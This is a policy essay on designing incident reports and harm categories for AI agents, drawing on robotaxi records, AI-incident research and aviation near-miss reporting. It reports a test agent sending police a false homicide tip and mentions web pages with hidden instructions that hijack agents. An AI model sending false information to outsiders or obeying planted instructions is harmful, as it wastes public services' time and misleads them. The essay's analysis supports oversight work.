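The state laws require little information. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York and Illinois require the same four items. This is enough information to alert an official, who can then call the company, but not enough to determine why an agent acted as it did.

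Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan considered what an investigator would need in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They argue that existing incident records rely too heavily on public information, which leaves out things like an agent's browsing history and its written reasoning. They sort possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built and trained the agent.
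- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as a web page with hidden instructions that hijack the agent.
- **Cognitive factors** are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted.

To tell these apart, they recommend that investigators get logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Some of this would go in the incident report, and developers and deployers would keep the rest and provide it on request.

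The Philadelphia case shows why investigators need more than one kind of record. The transcript contains the false message, but they would need Anthropic's instructions to see the gap in them, which is a contextual factor. Information about the browsing tool would show whether anything could have stopped the form from going out. The model's written reasoning, if Anthropic kept it, might show whether the model realized that real detectives could read the tip. With the transcript alone, an investigator might blame the model for something that was largely the fault of the test.

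Ezell and colleagues offer a framework but do not measure how often each factor causes incidents. Their proposal also creates a privacy risk, because an agent's logs can contain a user's private messages, passwords and medical details. Giving investigators access on request limits that exposure, but the company still has to store the data.

The AI Act goes further than the state laws on preserving evidence. After a serious incident, a provider must investigate and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the draft guidance, changing log files counts as such an alteration. The rule would be useful for AI agents, whose developers can replace a model or its instructions within hours. But it applies only after an incident that meets the Act's definition, so a company could alter its system after a false police tip without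 telling the authorities.

Most of this information is about causes, and it would not show how much time the Philadelphia police spent on the tip. Anthropic doesn't have that number, and none of the laws provides for asking the police for it.

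## Designing harm categories and incident reports for AI agents

A useful incident report for AI agents needs facts from both the company that ran the agent and the people whose time it took. Cities and regulators have dealt with incomplete robotaxi records for several years, and each gap suggests something to ask for in reports on agents.

### What should trigger a report

A company should have to file a report when its AI system interferes with someone outside the task, even if nobody gets hurt. Injury would have been the wrong trigger for a report at the Post Street fire in San Francisco, where a Cruise car kept a ladder truck from using its ladder. An interference trigger would cover that case and the car that drove over charged hoses on Anza Street.

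The definition of interference needs a limit, since every email takes up somebody's time. If an agent files a genuine tax return, the clerk who processes it is doing ordinary work. A simple test is whether the outsider would have avoided the wait or extra work if the system had behaved properly. The false murder tip clearly counts as interference under this test. Web crawlers are a harder case, because much of Wikimedia's extra traffic came from programs doing exactly what their owners wanted.

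The trigger should also cover near misses. A spam filter kept the Philadelphia tip away from detectives, but the next one might get through. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely. The trigger should also be broad because few regulators would have thought to list a harm like invented murder tips. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), reports can reveal new kinds of harm without a regulator having to list them first.

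### What the form should ask

An incident report form should record who outside the task lost something and which service the system interrupted. California's stoppage report puts a blocked fire station and a car inside a fire scene under one heading. Sidhu and colleagues propose a better template for AI in general. Reporters count affected non-users separately from users and can mark each number as known, estimated or unknown. But the template's list of harms, which includes physical, financial and reputational harm, has no entry for an interrupted service, so a blocked ambulance would have to go under "Other".

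Their template also ends an incident when the system returns to normal, though other people may still be affected. The log of the Waymo car that stopped an ambulance during the December 2025 blackout would show how long the car stood there, but not how late the ambulance was. The form therefore needs the start and end of the interference as the outsider experienced it, plus the times when the company noticed and responded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also argues for fuller timestamps. For AI agents, the most revealing number can be the time before anyone notices, which was 72 days for the Philadelphia tip.

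An incident report can also record who had to step in and for how long. At Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin, firefighters and police officers spent several minutes trying to wave Waymo cars out of an ambulance corridor after a mass shooting. A report that recorded only the ambulances' delays would leave out those minutes. With AI agents, the time people lose by stepping in may be the only harm, as it is when volunteers check a bogus security report for curl.

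The form should also show how many systems failed together, so that regulators don't mistake 1,593 long stops in one blackout for unrelated events. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If companies record every event and give those with the same cause a shared ID number, people can count them either way.

### Exposure, outside reports and repairs

Reports also need a measure of exposure, which Austin's log lacked. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes up how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. It recommends starting with a precise question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count, and over what period. For agents, one such question might be,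 "Of the forms that agents submit to government websites, how many cause unnecessary work for an employee each quarter?"

Agents have no obvious equivalent of miles driven. The number of tasks is a poor substitute, because an agent that only edits its user's spreadsheets rarely bothers anyone else, and including a million such tasks would make a harmful agent's incident rate look low. It would be better to count actions that reach outsiders, such as forms submitted, messages sent and files changed on other people's systems. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if nobody can narrow it to within a factor of 100, which seems sensible here too.

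The choice of denominator also matters for fairness. Koopman and Widen noted that 11 of 74 San Francisco fire department reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. That may be an unfair burden on the people who live there. But the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, and without a count of the emergencies that robotaxis encountered there, nobody can tell whether the cars behaved worse there than elsewhere.

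Outsiders, such as San Francisco's parking control officers, also need a way to file reports, because companies are unlikely to fill the gap by themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. This isn't surprising, since the filings are for investors, but it suggests that disclosure built around a company's own risks will leave out other people's losses.

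Automatic monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Someone should check each repair by comparing outside records from before and after it, as Austin's school bus cameras made possible. For an agent that sends unwanted forms, those records would be the receiving websites' counts, provided the sites can recognize an agent's submissions.

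### Five separate fields

Five fields are enough to sort most of these harms. They need to be separate because existing definitions often combine two of them, as the AI Act does with "serious and irreversible" disruptions. With separate fields, an analyst can record a citywide stall as large in scale and easy to reverse, and can search for either trait.

| Field | Choices | Post Street fire, 2023 | A bogus report to curl |
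|---|---|---|---|
| Party affected | Customer; emergency service; other public body; business or volunteer group; member of the public | Emergency service | Volunteer group |
| Type of harm | Injury; interrupted service; lost working time; lost money or property; false information; loss of privacy or other rights | Interrupted service | Lost working time; false information |
| How it came about | Hit something; stayed in the way; went where it shouldn't; sent something false or unwanted; used up shared capacity; ignored instructions | Stayed in the way | Sent something false |
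| Reversibility | Nothing left to put right; someone can put it right; nobody can; unknown | Unknown | Someone can, by rejecting the report |
| Scale | Events, systems failing at once, people or responses affected, total time lost | One car, one crew, a 30-second wait and then no ladder | One report, three or four volunteers, 1.5 to 12 hours in total |

A reporter can choose more than one answer in a field. "How it came about" covers only what an outsider could see. Finding the software fault usually requires the company's logs, so the company can add the technical cause later.

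Incident reports must allow "unknown" as an answer. At Post Street, nobody recorded whether anyone in the building needed the ladder. "Unknown" would also have suited the disputed ambulance delay at Seventh and Harrison.

The scale field should count events, not database entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these covered 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few entries summarized warnings or company statements about many users.

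### A sample report on the Philadelphia tip

The entries below use only what Anthropic, the police and the press have made public.

| Question | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent sent police a false tip about an open homicide case | Known |
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5, able to submit forms on live websites | Known |
| Assigned task | Invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out | Known |
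| Party affected | Philadelphia Police Department | Known |
| Service interrupted | None; the tip site flagged the message as spam | Known |
| Type of harm | False information; lost working time | Known |
| How it came about | Sent something false; the instructions did not rule out forms | Known |
| Sent, discovered, police told | 18 July, 28 September and 7 October 2026 | Known, but Anthropic gives 8 October for the last date |
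| Who had to step in | Police staff, who traced the tip, checked for a breach and met with the company | Hours unknown |
| Reversibility | Someone can put it right, by deleting the tip | Known |
| Scale | One tip from one agent | Known so far |
| Exposure | Forms that the same test submitted on live sites | Not public |
| Repair | A validation step for future tests; no live internet access for internal evaluations | Known |
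| Outside check on the repair | None published | Unknown |

The missing hours have to come from the police and the exposure from Anthropic, so Anthropic could file a first version of the report within days and let the police add to it later. Sidhu and colleagues suggest linking the first report to any follow-ups with a shared incident number.

The form deliberately leaves out most of the technical detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, lists the permissions, memory, tools, software versions, connections to other agents and exchanged messages that a full account of an agent can include. Requiring all of that for one message in a spam folder would be excessive. Ezell and colleagues want the report to identify the exact model version and the tools, with redacted logs where relevant, and the company to keep the rest for investigators.

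That only works if the company still has the logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for no storage. An incident like the Philadelphia tip could outlast the default period. One compromise is to delete the full conversation on schedule but keep a short record of each outside action, with the time, the website and what the agent did there.

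### Two minutes or thirty

A thirty-minute threshold would include the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in the blackout and, barely, the car that took 30 minutes to move from a fire near 18th Avenue and Balboa Street. It would exclude the eight minutes that Engine 2 spent stuck in its station and the four minutes that Rescue 2 lost on Julian Avenue. A two-minute threshold would include all four delays.

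The lower threshold also produces far more reports. Suppose a fleet causes 1,000 interruptions a year with an average length of five minutes, and short ones are much more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). If each report takes two hours to write, which is NHTSA's estimate for a crash report, the result is:

| Threshold | Reports | Share of all lost time covered | Hours of paperwork |
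|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 670 | 94% | 1,340 |
| Thirty minutes | 2 or 3 | Under 2% | About 5 |

If harm grows roughly in line with minutes lost, the thirty-minute rule misses nearly all of it, while saving nearly all the paperwork. A company can avoid most of this trade-off by having software log every interruption of two minutes or more in a spreadsheet and writing a full account only of those over thirty minutes. Neither limit would cover the 30-second wait at Post Street, so interference with an emergency service should be reported however brief it is.

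For AI agents, the threshold should apply to the total time outsiders lose across all events with the same cause. At 15 minutes each, none of the 20 reported visa applications would reach the 30-minute limit alone, but together they would total five hours.

### Estimating what both sides missed

Even with a good form, the agency and the company will both miss events. Matching their lists gives an estimate of how many. Suppose an agency logs 60 events in a year, a company logs 80, and 24 appear in both. The agency caught 24 of the company's 80, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all events, then its 60 entries imply a total of 200:

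**60 × 80 / 24 = 200**

The two lists contain 116 different events between them, so about 84 would be on neither.

Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. Sango, Testa and colleagues (2016), in *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, used it in Bamako, Mali, where health facilities had 3,587 records of road crash victims over four months, the police had 1,432, and 603 matched. They estimated 8,512 victims (95% interval 8,041 to 8,982), of whom the police had recorded only 17%. They used a version of the formula that works better for small numbers:

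**(first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (matches + 1) − 1**

For the 60, 80 and 24 events it gives 197, with a 95% interval of about 148 to 245.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four assumptions behind the method. Applied to AI incidents, they are:

1. The lists are independent. A company breaks this assumption if it logs an event only because the agency phoned about it.
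2. People match the events correctly. If they overlook six of the 24 matches, the estimate rises to 267. If they add six false matches, it falls to 160.
3. Every event has the same chance of getting onto a given list.
4. Both lists cover the same set of events, which means the same places, dates and definition.

Equal chances are the least realistic of these. A robotaxi parked on a hose in front of a fire crew will probably end up on both lists, while an ambulance that quietly takes the next street may end up on neither. Suppose there were really 500 events, of which 50 were conspicuous:

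| Events | True number | Agency's list | Company's list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 35 | 21 | 50 |
| Quiet | 450 | 30 | 45 | 3 | 450 |
| All together | 500 | 60 | 80 | 24 | 200 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still estimates 200 events and misses 300. When both lists favor the same conspicuous events, the estimate is better read as a minimum.

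Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer in this tidy example, but the estimate for quiet events depends on three matches. With two, it would rise from 450 to 675. The bias is plausible in practice, as *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* suggests that police may be more likely to file reports on crashes with more injuries, deaths and damage.

Two lists alone can't reveal the problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that nobody can directly test whether the lists are independent or whether all events have an equal chance of appearing on them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources. For robotaxis, a third list could come from cameras on buses or fire engines. Adding more lists won't help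 with events that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

San Francisco can't try this for the blackout while Waymo keeps its detailed data confidential. For AI agents, the company can make its list more easily than an agency can, because the company can search its transcripts. An agency's list will stay nearly empty as long as its staff can't tell which messages came from agents.

### What aviation does with near misses

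American aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1975 by making it safer to admit them. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics or anyone else can report a hazard to NASA. The FAA regulates aviation and can punish violations, so it has NASA, which has no such power, collect the reports. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying strip of the form to the reporter, and publishes what it learns. NASA (2021) describes the system as voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive.

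The immunity is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can also act on evidence from other sources. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names attached.

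An independent collector of incident reports would suit AI agents well. An engineer who notices an agent sending strange forms may not want to report an employer's mistake to a regulator, or their own mistake to the employer. The same goes for remote assistants, such as the one who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

The immunity should take a different form for companies. A pilot makes an occasional mistake, but a company can run the same faulty agent a million times. If reporting within 10 days always protected the company from a penalty, it could keep filing reports instead of fixing the agent. The five-year condition would cause the opposite problem, because a large developer would probably soon have a violation on record and lose its protection. A better rule would protect individual employees fully, and protect a company only for the first report of a fault that it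 then repairs.

Removing names from incident reports also protects anonymity less well when only a few companies run the most capable agents. In the Philadelphia case, a description of the test might be enough to identify Anthropic. Even when a report is confidential, the people affected must still be told about the incident. Voluntary reports can't replace searches of the logs, because an agent's operator may not know that a near miss happened, while pilots often do.

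### Why companies withhold safety data

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 people from 12 organizations working on automated driving about why companies rarely share their records of crashes and near crashes. All of them saw benefits in sharing, but most did not want to make the data public. They worried that it would show rivals how a company defines a dangerous situation, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where its cars fail. It could also raise questions about liability. One interviewee called the data "the new gold," and another described a data-labeling department of 600 to 700 people, which helps explain why a company wouldn't want to give the results away.

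The interviewees thought privacy was a problem they could solve, since most already blurred the faces of people on the street. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that companies sometimes use privacy as an excuse.

Most of this secrecy concerns detailed recordings and the labels that staff add to them. A row listing the time, the place and how many minutes a fire engine lost reveals very little about how a car's software works. Companies would still object because it shows where the car fails and who might be liable, but the fire crew already knows about the failure.

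Sandhaus and colleagues recommend separating the knowledge companies need to share for safety from the knowledge they can keep private. They also suggest universities as intermediaries, and several interviewees were more willing to share data with academics than with competitors. For AI agents, this could mean publishing the five fields and the exposure while giving transcripts only to investigators or a trusted research group.

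Privacy is a stronger objection for agents than for cars, because finding every identifying detail in a long conversation is harder than blurring a face. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal information even from anonymized data. That risk is a good reason to keep transcripts out of the public report, but the report can still include the number of hours a police department lost.

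The study is small, and the researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts in 2023. The interviewees all worked on driving, so it is only a guess that AI developers think the same way, though they have similar reasons to.

### Noise, gaming and attribution

An open reporting form will attract junk, just as curl's did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents could help file incident reports but also calls for filters against floods of spurious ones. Asking for one detail that staff can check, such as a license plate or the exact time of a form submission, would remove some of the junk with little effort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends consolidating reports so that overlapping systems don't wear people out.

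Companies will also adapt to whatever number regulators publish. If the rule counts stops of two minutes or more, a company could program its cars to creep forward after 110 seconds. Publishing the number of stops in narrow bands of duration would reveal this as a cluster just under the limit. A developer could also improve its agents' rate by submitting thousands of harmless forms, so the raw counts should appear next to the rate. The best protection is a list that the company doesn't control. If the company's count of blocked fire engines falls by half and the fire department's doesn't, someone should investigate the difference.

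It is hard to prove that a delay or a wasted hour led to something worse, but an incident report can record the event without that proof. For example, it can state that an ambulance waited three minutes and leave open whether the wait harmed the patient.

The other difficulty is finding out whose agent it was. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that the company that runs an agent may not see its effects on others. Agents could attach an identifying code to every form and message, and a central office could use the code to forward complaints to the right company. The Philadelphia police could have traced the false tip to Anthropic in July if it had carried such a code and someone had looked in the spam folder. People who want to hide their agents would leave the code off, so the records would be most complete for the developers that cooperate.
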